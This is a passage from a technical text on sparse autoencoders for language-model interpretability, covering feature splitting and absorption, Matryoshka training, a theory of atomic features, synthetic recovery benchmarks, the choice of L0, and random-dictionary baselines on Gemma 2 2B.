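Bricken and colleagues had seen latents divide in this way in their one-layer model, and called it feature splitting. Their dictionary with 512 latents has a single base64 latent, which is active on all base64 text. The dictionary with 4,096 latents has three, which together cover about the same text, and the one with 16,384 has many more.

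One of the three latents responds mainly to letters and another to digits. These two make nearly the same next tokens more likely, but the digit latent gives much less weight to another digit, because the tokeniser would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token. The third latent is active when the encoded data is ordinary text. The team worked this out after noticing that it responds strongly to "ICAgICAg", which is six spaces in base64. The split therefore revealed distinctions in the language model that nobody had thought to look for.

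Latents also split in the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. A San Francisco latent in the smallest dictionary corresponds to two latents in the next and eleven in the largest. The two larger dictionaries also cover new subjects. Both have a group of latents about earthquakes, and the team found nothing similar near the San Francisco latent in the smallest dictionary.

Latents can merge as well as split when the dictionary grows, so the splits do not always form a tree. One of Bricken and colleagues' larger dictionaries has more than a hundred latents for the word "the" in different contexts. In the smallest dictionary, a latent for "the" in mathematical text makes continuations such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely. The dictionary with 16,384 latents has a version for machine learning that promotes "dataset" and "classifier", and one for abstract algebra that promotes "quotient"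 and "subgroup".

These latents could be an artefact of the sparsity penalty. Even if the language model represents "the" and "abstract algebra" separately, the penalty is lower for a dictionary that uses one latent for the combination than for one that uses two. Bricken and colleagues suspected that the model does represent some combinations directly, because this allows sharper predictions. With separate features, the model could only add the words likely after "the" to the words likely in algebra. Finding a combined latent is compatible with both explanations.

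### Absorption, with the word "elephant"

A related problem leaves the general latent in place but makes it unreliable. Let $p$ be the unit direction for "starts with E" and $c$ a perpendicular unit direction for "elephant". The activation vector is $p$ for "engine" (ignoring everything else about engines) and $p + c$ for "elephant". Here are two dictionaries with two latents each:

| Dictionary | Directions | Code for "engine" | Code for "elephant" | Sum of activations for "elephant" |
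|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | $p$ and $c$ | $(1,\ 0)$ | $(1,\ 1)$ | 2 |
| Absorbing | $p$ and $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$ | $(1,\ 0)$ | $(0,\ 1.41)$ | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both words exactly, but the absorbing dictionary needs only one latent for "elephant", so it has a lower L1 penalty and a lower L0. With TopK, this leaves room for another latent to be active. A linear encoder can produce the absorbing dictionary's codes. The encoder direction $p - c$ gives the first latent a value of 1 on "engine" and 0 on "elephant", and $\sqrt{2}\,c$ gives the second latent values of 0 and 1.41. Tilting an encoder direction away from a neighbour can therefore remove interference, but it can also remove a correct activation.

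Someone reading through the first latent's activations would see words like "engine", "echo" and "east" and conclude that it detects an initial E. But it would miss "elephant", and ablating it would not remove the model's information about that word's first letter, because the second latent carries it.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named this effect and found it in the Gemma Scope autoencoders. Latents that appeared to track first letters varied widely in accuracy, and none matched a linear probe trained on the activation vectors. Adjusting the dictionary size and L0 helped only partly. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one latent responds to "she", "girl" and female names, including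 "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer responds to "Lily", which has its own latent.

The usual measure of absorption also uses first letters. A probe trained on the activation vectors shows that the first letter is represented, and the absorption rate reflects how often the main latents for that letter fail to activate on words that begin with it. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for splitting that adds latents to a first-letter classifier and counts the letter as split if another latent raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. First letters are convenient because the right answer is always clear, but they are only one kind of general feature.

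### Matryoshka autoencoders

Bussmann and colleagues changed the loss so that a gap in a general latent becomes costly. They order the latents and choose several sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n = m$. The first $m_1$ latents have to reconstruct the activation vector without the others, then the first $m_2$, and so on, like Russian dolls:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert x - \hat{x}^{(m_i)} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}, \qquad \hat{x}^{(m_i)} = b + \sum_{j=1}^{m_i} z_j\, d_j .$$

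$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is Gao and colleagues' auxiliary loss for dead latents.

In the "elephant" example, suppose $m_1 = 1$ and $m_2 = 2$, and each active latent adds a penalty of 0.25. On "elephant", the separate dictionary's first latent reconstructs $p$ but not $c$, so the error is 1. The absorbing dictionary's first latent is off, so it reconstructs neither and the error is 2.

| Dictionary | Error with the first latent only | Error with both | Sparsity cost | Ordinary loss | Matryoshka loss |
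|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Absorbing | 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.25 |

The ordinary loss favours the absorbing dictionary, and the Matryoshka loss favours the separate one.

Bussmann and colleagues tested this on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B at layer 12, with 65,536 latents and five nested sizes starting at 2,048. They used BatchTopK to choose the active latents and compared the result with an ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder trained on the same data. With an average of 40 active latents:

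| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |

Training the Matryoshka autoencoder took about 50% longer than training an ordinary one. Its reconstructions were slightly worse, but at higher L0 they harmed the language model's predictions no more than the ordinary autoencoder's did. An automated test found the latents about equally interpretable. The Matryoshka latents were clearly better at isolating a single concept, for example when the team ablated latents for gender to stop a classifier from using it to guess a person's profession. As the dictionary grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, the Matryoshka autoencoders did as well or better on almost every measure, while the other designs often got worse.

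Nested training can still allow absorption within a group, at least when the nested sizes are fixed. In the Gemma experiment, the last group runs from latent 30,721 to latent 65,536, and the loss has no term for reconstruction with only part of that group. If a general feature and its special cases all fall in the last group, the loss rewards absorption as much as it would without nesting. This is most likely for rare subjects, which are also the ones people build large dictionaries to find. First letters are common and probably fall in an early group, so the 0.05 may understate absorption for rarer subjects. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also notes that nested training does not remove all of these faults.

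### The case against a single correct dictionary

Splitting and absorption make it doubtful that a dictionary is a list of the language model's own features, and two results from 2025 strengthened the doubt. Paulo and Belrose reported that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different latents when only the random seed differs. Leask and colleagues argued, in the words of their title, that *Sparse autoencoders do not find canonical units of analysis*. As Bussmann and colleagues summarise that work, only a third of the latents represented new concepts when the dictionary doubled, while the rest covered much the same concepts as the smaller dictionary using fewer active latents. Leask and colleagues also trained autoencoders on the decoder directions and found that many latents break down into more basic parts.

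How different two dictionaries look depends on what counts as the same latent. Bricken and colleagues matched latents from two separately trained transformers by their activations. In one pair, both latents respond to "pone", an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE* in citations, and their activations have a correlation of 0.98. Both correctly make a full stop more likely as the next token. But their effects across the whole vocabulary are negatively correlated, because the effects on all other tokens are essentially noise.

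### A theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a fixed set of true features is compatible with all this variation. Their starting assumption is that every activation vector is exactly

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i\, a_i ,$$

with $N$ "atomic" directions $a_i$, of which at most $K$ are active at once, all with positive strengths. The directions must also be distinct enough that, for some positive $\gamma$,

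$$\lVert A v \rVert_2 \ge \gamma \lVert v \rVert_2 \quad \text{for every } v \text{ with at most } 2K \text{ non-zero entries},$$

where $A$ is the matrix with the directions as columns. This rules out two different codes for the same vector. If two codes have at most $K$ active features each, their difference has at most $2K$ non-zero entries, so $A$ can map it to zero only if it is zero. The three directions 120 degrees apart satisfy the condition for $K = 1$ but not for $K = 2$, because they add up to zero.

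The uniqueness theorem also assumes that the inputs are rich. Every set of $K$ features has to occur together somewhere, in enough different proportions that no finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces contains them all. Now take any other dictionary that reconstructs every vector exactly, with $m$ directions and at most $k$ active. It must be the atomic dictionary, perhaps in a different order, if it has

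- the same size and sparsity ($m = N$ and $k = K$),
- fewer active latents ($k < K$), or
- fewer directions and less than twice as many active latents ($m < N$ and $k < 2K$).

The atomic dictionary does not meet the second or third condition, so no exact dictionary can meet them. A smaller exact dictionary therefore needs at least $2K$ active latents on some inputs. But the theorem does not rule out different dictionaries with more than $N$ directions, and text is unlikely to be as rich as the theorem requires, because some features, such as "starts with E" and "starts with F", never describe the same word.

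The second result, the recovery principle, concerns dictionaries that are too small and only approximate. Let $p_i$ be the probability that feature $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these probabilities for all features except the $m$ most common. The dictionary recovers every feature with

$$p_i \ge C\, T(m),$$

where $C$ does not depend on $m$ or $N$. Recovery means that some dictionary direction is close to the feature's direction and some latent is active on nearly the same inputs. As the dictionary grows, $T(m)$ falls and the condition covers rarer features, while the common ones stay covered. The proof makes four further assumptions:

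- The dictionary uses the true number of active features, $K$.
- Its error is within a constant factor of the best possible for its size.
- No feature is nearly always present when another one is.
- The strengths of active features vary over a continuous range, without clustering at particular values.

The guarantee covers few features relative to the dictionary's size. If the probabilities fall as $1/i^2$, then $T(m)$ is proportional to $1/m$, and the condition holds for about the $\sqrt{m/C}$ most common features. Even with $C = 1$, this is 64 features for 4,096 latents and 362 for 131,072. In the team's simulations, dictionaries recovered a much larger share. The proofs are correct, and formal versions were checked in Lean, but language models may not satisfy the assumptions.

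### Parents that disappear and return

The third assumption fails under absorption, because "starts with E" is always present when "elephant" is. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a version of the result for families in which a general feature (the parent) accompanies exactly one of two specific features (the children). A large enough dictionary then has one latent that is active whenever the parent is present, and another for each child.

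This result differs from the "elephant" example, where an absorbing dictionary was exact and sparser, because both features in that example had strength 1. Suppose instead that "elephant" has strength 2 in some context, so $x = p + 2c$. The absorbing dictionary would have to represent this as $2(p + c) - p$, but activations cannot be negative. Its best code has an error of 0.5. With a penalty of 0.25 per active latent, its total loss is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for the separate dictionary. The theorem assumes that the strengths of parent and child vary widely, including cases in which the child is stronger. If the strengths hardly vary, as may be true of the spelling of a particular word, this pressure against absorption is missing.

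The theory also predicts how a family changes as its share of the dictionary grows. For example, "pet" could be the parent of "dog" and "cat". If the family has only one latent, that latent points mostly along "pet" and is active for both animals. With two latents, the best choice is "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no latent is active for pets in general. With three, there can again be a general latent alongside one for each animal, but only if two latents may be active for the same animal. A tight sparsity limit can therefore keep the parent out of a dictionary of any size.

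### Tests from 512 to 131,072 latents

Embedding models turn a whole text into one vector for uses such as search. Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two of them, Google's gemini-embedding-2 ($d = 3{,}072$) and llama-embed-nemotron-8b ($d = 4{,}096$). They trained TopK autoencoders of nine sizes on 90 million texts, and raised $k$ from 32 for the smallest autoencoder to 128 for the largest.

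They first looked for latents that persist as the dictionary grows. They counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, and allowed each latent only one partner. In the 4,096-latent dictionaries, 72.6% of directions for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match in every larger dictionary. When they matched latents by correlation between activations instead, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%. More common features were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts.

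A similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. The absorbing direction $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$ has a similarity of 0.707 with $p$, so it would narrowly count as a match for the pure feature. The figures based on activations are therefore more reliable evidence, and they are slightly lower.

This persistence is consistent with the result of Leask and colleagues, because many latents can persist while the rest split. Suppose a dictionary grows from 4,096 to 8,192 latents and a third of the larger one, about 2,730 latents, is new. The other 5,460 cover the old subjects. If 70% of the original latents persist, they account for about 2,870 of these. That leaves about 2,590 latents to replace the 1,230 that did not persist, or roughly two for each. The figures come from different models, so this example shows only that both results can be true.

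For the second test, the team trained 16,384-latent dictionaries on five different collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia and one that excluded it. Between 26% and 59% of the directions matched from one collection to another. For PCA, the median match rate was 1% and the highest was 15%. Far too many latents matched for the overlap to be accidental, but in every comparison at least 41% had no match. The overlap between the two embedding models was even lower. Their largest dictionaries shared about 11,000 latents, or roughly 8%, at a correlation of 0.7.

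For the third test, the team used features with known hierarchies: the first letters of texts, places and biological species. On average, recovery at every level was best with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. In some cases, the parent disappeared at intermediate sizes and then returned. The next table gives the share of texts with each two-letter beginning on which the best latent for an initial "a" was active, for the Gemini model:

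| Latents | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the dictionary with 2,048 latents, separate latents had replaced the general latent for most instances of the beginnings "ab", "ap" and "as". In the dictionary with 131,072, the general latent reappeared, and each of the four beginnings also had its own latent.

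The cause may be $k$, the number of latents allowed per text, more than dictionary size. The largest dictionaries had four times the $k$ of the small ones, and when the team gave the small ones the same $k$, the dip disappeared. Peng and colleagues conclude that splitting may come mainly from too strict a limit on active latents. Raising $k$ may therefore be a practical way to get stable latents, since it takes much less compute than training a dictionary 64 times larger. The result also leaves less evidence that parents return because of size alone.

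### From embeddings to intermediate layers

These tests used text embeddings, so they give no evidence about whether the theory holds for a language model's residual stream. An embedding summarises a text for comparison with other texts, so topics probably account for much of its content. The residual stream at one token holds the information that later layers use, including grammar, position in the passage and preparations for the next word. Some of this information is present nearly all the time, and some follows almost automatically from the current token, which fits poorly with the theory's assumptions about co-occurrence and varying strengths. The theory also assumes that a sparse sum describes every vector exactly, but Gao and colleagues found an error on GPT-4 that did not seem to shrink with dictionary size. Peng and colleagues name the residual stream as a natural next test.

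In the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, the latents close to the one for the Golden Gate Bridge include those for Alcatraz and the Presidio, two other San Francisco landmarks. Peng and colleagues think these directions are similar because each contains part of a common San Francisco feature, and that the L1 penalty was too strong for that feature to have its own active latent. If they are right, a dictionary of the same size with a lower $\lambda$ should have a general San Francisco latent, and the directions for the landmarks should be further apart. In the Gemini embeddings, the median similarity between latents for text beginnings fell from 0.144 with 32,768 latents to 0.008 with 131,072.

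In Bussmann and colleagues' results on Gemma 2 2B, ordinary dictionaries got worse with size. This doesn't settle the matter, because the comparison averaged over the same L0 values at every size, and Peng and colleagues also expect splitting under that condition. A fair test would raise $k$ along with the number of latents on one layer's residual stream, and compare absorption with that of a Matryoshka autoencoder. However, Huang and colleagues found that rare latents in GPT-2 became less reliable under paraphrase as $k$ rose. Until someone runs such a test, it is reasonable to expect the most common latents of an intermediate layer to recur in other dictionaries, and to check any rare latent in a second dictionary before relying on it.

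## Synthetic activations: recovery of known directions

Nobody knows the true directions in a real language model, so researchers cannot tell from a good reconstruction whether an autoencoder has found them. Agreement between two dictionaries is only indirect evidence. To test recovery directly, researchers build artificial activation vectors from a set of directions they choose. They add a few of these directions together to make each vector, train an autoencoder on the vectors alone, and compare its decoder with the chosen directions.

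### The first test

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge at Conjecture ran the first test of this kind for interpreting language models, in their 2022 interim report. They drew twice as many random directions as dimensions, made some features more common than others, and made some tend to occur together. To measure recovery, they found the decoder direction most similar to each true direction $a_j$ and averaged these similarities over all $N$ true directions:

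$$\text{MMCS} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \max_i \frac{a_j \cdot d_i}{\lVert a_j \rVert \, \lVert d_i \rVert} .$$

A perfect dictionary has an MMCS (mean max cosine similarity) of 1, whatever the order of its latents, and surplus latents do not lower the score. In the "elephant" example, the true directions were $p$ and $c$, and the absorbing dictionary had $p$ and $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$. Its score is $(1 + 0.71)/2 \approx 0.85$, although one of its two directions is wrong by 45 degrees. Counting the true directions that have a close match is therefore more informative than the average.

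A ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty recovered nearly all the directions when the penalty was within a roughly tenfold range. Below that range, reconstruction error was low but recovery was poor. Dictionaries up to eight times larger than the true number of features still worked but needed a stronger penalty.

The team could not tune the penalty this way on a real model, so they looked for signs that do not depend on knowing the true directions. One was agreement between dictionaries of different sizes. They reasoned that two wrong dictionaries are unlikely to be wrong in the same way. These signs were unclear on their first small language model. In a brief follow-up, *A small update to the sparse coding interim research report*, the results for a tiny language model looked much more like those for the artificial data.

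### 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions

Autoencoders for language models often have 32 or more times as many latents as dimensions, which makes recovery harder than in the 2022 test. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore drew 3,200 random unit directions in 100 dimensions and generated

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i \, c_i \, a_i ,$$

where $b_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is active and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is a random strength, typically near 1. The features are independent of one another. In one version of the data, each is active with probability 0.00625, so an average of 20 are active at once. In the other, the probabilities range from about one in 16 to one in 300,000, again with about 20 active on average.

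Every autoencoder had the correct number of latents (3,200) and the correct L0 (20), two values that users normally have to guess.

| Design | Directions recovered, equal frequencies | Directions recovered, unequal frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

In the BatchTopK figure, a true direction counts as recovered if its cosine similarity to some decoder direction is above 0.8. The best of 3,200 random directions would typically reach only about 0.34. With equal frequencies, the three designs that failed still explained about 67% of the variance, and with unequal frequencies all four explained about 71%.

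In the unequal case, the autoencoders recovered almost exclusively the most frequent features. Matryoshka recovered somewhat more features of middling frequency but missed some of the most common ones. The percentage of features recovered understates how much of the activity those features account for. Given the range of probabilities, the most common 8% of features supply about 55% of all activations, and the most common 43% supply almost 99%. This is little help to someone who cares about rare features, such as one for a particular dangerous topic.

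Common features are also the easiest to recover under Peng and colleagues' recovery principle. But the principle assumes that the dictionary's error is close to the minimum, which is near zero for these data, so it does not cover autoencoders that leave 29% of the variance unexplained.

### Good reconstruction from wrong directions

A large dictionary can fit vectors even if its directions are unrelated to the true ones. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the first step of matching pursuit picks a direction whose cosine similarity with the vector is about 0.34. Subtracting its contribution removes $0.34^2$, or about 12%, of the squared length. Later steps remove slightly less because the best directions are already in use. If each of 20 steps removes 10% of what remains, the final error is $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$ of the original squared length, for an explained variance of 0.88.

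This is a rough estimate, and the autoencoders in the experiment choose their latents in one pass, without such a search. But it shows that a dictionary can reach an explained variance of 0.67 without containing any correct directions. It only needs enough directions spread around the space for some combination of 20 to point roughly the right way. Korznikov and colleagues consider the result unsurprising, since learning a dictionary from data is NP-hard in general and good solutions need not be unique.

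An explained variance of 0.67 is arguably poor here. The data contain no noise, so the true directions and strengths would explain all of the variance, and missing a third of it is a clear sign of failure. A similar figure is much harder to interpret on a real model, because nobody knows how much of the variance a sparse sum could explain. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, explained at least 65%.

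### How hard the test is

Suppose the decoder matches the true directions exactly, each latent's encoder direction equals its decoder direction, and every active feature has strength 1. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.1 in magnitude. With 20 active features, interference adds a random amount with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{20} \times 0.1 \approx 0.45$ to each pre-activation. The pre-activations of the 20 correct latents are scattered around 1, and those of the other 3,180 around 0. About 40 of the wrong latents still exceed 1. If the encoder keeps the 20 latents with the largest pre-activations, only about seven of them are correct.

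A search can do better than one pass, but it also has limits. Compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements, has a rule of thumb for them. To find which $k$ of $m$ features are active, one needs a number of measurements proportional to

$$k \ln\frac{m}{k} ,$$

which is roughly the logarithm of the number of ways to choose $k$ features from $m$. The measurements here are the $d$ entries of the activation vector. For 20 of 3,200 features, the formula gives about 101, just above the 100 dimensions available.

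The rule does not specify the value of its constant. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) estimated it by giving a standard iterative solver the true dictionary and varying the number of dimensions. With 50 to 200 features, the solver began to recover the activations almost perfectly when the number of dimensions was about twice the formula's value.

| Case | Features | Active | $k \ln(m/k)$ | Twice that | Dimensions |
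|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 | 20 | 101 | 203 | 100 |
| SynthSAEBench | 16,384 | 34 | 210 | 420 | 768 |
| Hypothetical language model | 1,000,000 | 100 | 921 | 1,842 | 4,096 |

By this estimate, Korznikov and colleagues' vectors have only half the dimensions that a practical solver would need, even with the true dictionary. Each vector still determines its sparse code in principle, because any 100 random directions in 100 dimensions are almost certainly linearly independent. A vector made from 20 of them therefore has no other exact code with 80 or fewer active latents, though finding the right code could take an enormous search.

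The hypothetical language model has more dimensions than it needs, although its feature counts are guesses. Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic test would only be harder. Adding correlations between features would probably make it harder, but adding more dimensions per active feature would make it easier.

### What the success of TopK implies

The test measures whether an autoencoder finds the directions, not whether it computes the right code for each vector. TopK found nearly all of the directions when the frequencies were equal, so the data contained enough information, and the other three designs failed because of how they learn. An autoencoder also seems able to learn correct directions while its encoder makes many mistakes, perhaps because interference averages out over many vectors.

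Barin-Pacela and colleagues found the same combination of a good dictionary and a poor encoder in a smaller test, with 100 features, 10 of them active, in 47 dimensions. TopK's decoder directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, but only 49% of the latents it activated were correct. When the iterative solver replaced the encoder and used TopK's dictionary, the correlation with the true activations was about 0.87. Replacing the encoder hardly helped ReLU and JumpReLU, because their dictionaries were wrong.

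Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its hard limit on the number of active latents for each vector, which leaves training less freedom to find other solutions. The result is still surprising because the number of active features in their data varies from vector to vector, mostly between about 11 and 29, and BatchTopK and JumpReLU, unlike TopK, can adapt to that variation. BatchTopK had reconstructed activations better than TopK on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, but these results show that better reconstruction need not mean better recovery.

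The advantage may not last at larger scale. With 5,000 features, Barin-Pacela and colleagues' TopK autoencoder did about as badly as the others, and only 3% of the latents it activated were correct. This is weak evidence because each feature appeared only about ten times on average in their training set, which had 5,000 vectors with 10 active features each. Korznikov and colleagues trained TopK successfully with 3,200 features.

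Korznikov and colleagues call TopK's success an artefact of the simplified data, because on Gemma 2 2B it scored little better than TopK autoencoders with partly random weights. That inference is open to doubt, since they also argue that the scores used on real models cannot show whether a dictionary has the right directions.

### Features that depend on one another

Independent random directions leave out much of the structure one would expect in a language model, where features for related subjects occur together, some features imply others, and related features may have similar directions. SynthSAEBench, the synthetic data on which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested matching pursuit, includes some of this structure. Of its 16,384 features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees in which a child feature can be active only when its parent is, and siblings are never active together. Features are also correlated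 across trees.

None of the five designs recovered these features perfectly. Matryoshka did best, with a top F1 score of about 0.88 for detecting when features are active. Simple classifiers trained with the correct labels reached 0.97 for the 4,096 most common features, so the vectors contained the information needed to detect them. The autoencoders had only 4,096 latents, as the benchmark recommends, which makes them more likely to mix several features in one latent. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) assumes that autoencoders of this size learn roughly the 4,096 most common features, which would fit the bias towards frequent features in the simpler data.

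Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four designs on SynthSAEBench and got a different ranking:

| Design | Explained variance, $k = 20$ | MMCS, $k = 20$ | Explained variance, $k = 100$ | MMCS, $k = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

Matryoshka ranked last here but first in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's study. The two groups used different training settings and different measures of recovery, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test plain TopK. They also found that the old L1 design recovered directions best when feature strengths varied widely. Any one of these rankings alone is a weak basis for choosing a design for a real model.

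Making synthetic data more realistic requires knowing how features are structured in real language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that nobody knows how many features a language model has, how strongly they are correlated, or how deep their hierarchies go. Some features may not be single directions.

### Too few or too many active latents

Both groups' choices of L0 matter, because a wrong value can itself produce wrong directions. Take two perpendicular features of strength 1. They occur together in 30% of inputs, each occurs alone in 10%, and the rest have neither. Here is the average squared error of two dictionaries with the best possible non-negative codes:

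| Dictionary | At most one active latent | At most two |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ and $a_2$ | 0.30 | 0 |
| $a_1$ and $(a_1 + a_2)/\sqrt{2}$ | 0.05 | 0.05 |

If only one latent can be active at a time, the correct dictionary misses one feature whenever both are present. The mixed dictionary represents the pair exactly and makes an error only when the second feature appears alone, so training to reduce error would lead to the mixed dictionary. If two latents can be active, the correct dictionary has the lower error.

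Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, showed that an autoencoder can learn the wrong directions when its L0 is only slightly below the true number of active features. They used five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions, with an average of two active at a time. One feature, the shared feature, was positively correlated with each of the other four. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions. Another, with an L0 of 1.8, started from the correct solution, but training mixed some of the shared feature into the other four latents. When the correlations were negative, training mixed in a negative amount of the shared feature. In a language model, a latent for French poetry might then contain a small negative amount of a "Harry Potter" feature.

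This example has no superposition, so overlapping directions are not the cause. A wrong L0 does not explain Korznikov and colleagues' main result either, because their features were independent and their L0 was correct.

A larger experiment used 50 features in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average. At an L0 of 11, the autoencoder found the correct directions. At an L0 of 5, every latent deviated from the correct direction, and those for the most common features deviated most. At 18, some latents mixed features, but many were still correct. Setting L0 too low therefore did more damage than setting it too high, which may explain why all four designs in the SynthSAEBench table did better with 100 active latents than with 20, even though 20 is closer to the true average of 34.

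At an L0 of 5, the trained autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an autoencoder with the true directions had an error of 4.88. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that below the true L0, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the expected error, so gradient descent moves away from it wherever training starts. These results undermine the usual way of comparing designs, plotting reconstruction error against L0, because if L0 is too low, a method that found the true directions would look worse than one that mixed them. They also weaken the 2022 idea of checking one dictionary against another, because two autoencoders with the same low L0 may make the same mistakes.

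Starting training with a high L0 is safer than starting with a low one. The autoencoder still learned the correct features when L0 fell from 20 to 11 during training, but many directions stayed wrong when L0 rose from 2 to 11.

To look for the right L0 in a real model, they measured the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions. Latents that contain parts of the same features point in more similar directions, and in the artificial data this average was lowest at the true L0. They then trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In both, the average rose sharply below an L0 of about 200, and simple classifiers using a few latents also worked best near that value.

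Many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100, and Google DeepMind recommends 30 to 60 for most uses of its Gemma 3 collection. If the right L0 is closer to 200, many of their latents are probably mixtures. The evidence for a precise value is weaker, because for one layer of Gemma the average stayed almost flat over a wide range above 200. There may not be a single best value. At an L0 of 750, some Gemma latents seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed, which suggests that 750 was too low for some features and too high for others.

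## Gemma 2 2B: trained dictionaries against partly random ones

Researchers have no known directions to compare against in real language models, so they judge autoencoders by scores for reconstruction, interpretability and usefulness. To test whether such a score is evidence that training has found meaningful directions, they can run a null test, which means calculating the same score for a dictionary whose directions are random and so have no particular meaning. If the score is good evidence, the random dictionary should do much worse than a trained one.

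### Three partly random autoencoders

Korznikov and colleagues ran this test on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B at layer 12, where $d = 2{,}304$. Each autoencoder had 73,728 latents, an expansion factor of 32, and trained on 500 million tokens of web text. The L0 values were 80, 115, 160, 225 and 320. Alongside each fully trained autoencoder, the team trained three baselines on the same data:

| Baseline | What stays random | What training can still change |
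|---|---|---|
| Frozen Decoder | the dictionary directions | the encoder, and so when and how strongly each direction is used |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | most of each dictionary direction, which must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start | the encoder, and each dictionary direction within that limit |
| Frozen Encoder | the encoder directions | the activation thresholds and the dictionary directions |

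The headline results, for an L0 of 160, take different baselines for different scores:

| Score | Fully trained | Baseline | Which baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | Soft-Frozen Decoder |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 | Soft-Frozen Decoder |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 | Frozen Decoder |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | Soft-Frozen Decoder |

No single baseline did this well throughout. These are the scores for the BatchTopK design:

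| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | Sparse probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The Frozen Decoder in these tables has a slight advantage because the team drew its directions from a distribution with the same covariance as Gemma's activation vectors. This made directions along which the activations vary a lot more likely to be drawn. With directions drawn uniformly, the Frozen Decoder's explained variance was only 0.43.

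The team repeated the experiment on a later layer of Gemma and on a layer of Llama 3 8B. Across all three layers, full training gave significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons, better single-latent sparse probing in 21 and better causal editing in 20. With only three training runs per autoencoder, the experiment may have missed real differences in some of the remaining comparisons. The paper's claim that the baselines "match" full training is therefore too strong for most of these results. Still, the gaps are much smaller than one would expect if the scores depended mainly on having the right directions.

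### How random is the Soft-Frozen Decoder?

A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees. At that limit, a dictionary direction has the form

$$d_i = 0.8\, r_i + 0.6\, u_i ,$$

where $r_i$ is the random start and $u_i$ is any unit vector perpendicular to it. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. Training can therefore give a latent a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any feature, some 30 times the chance level.

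Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any of the 73,728 directions being able to reach a given feature's exact direction is below $10^{-315}$. That rules out exact alignment but leaves plenty of room for partial alignment. Their own experiment with tighter limits suggests that partial alignment matters:

| Required similarity to the random start | Largest learned component | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
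|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (Frozen Decoder, uniform start) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

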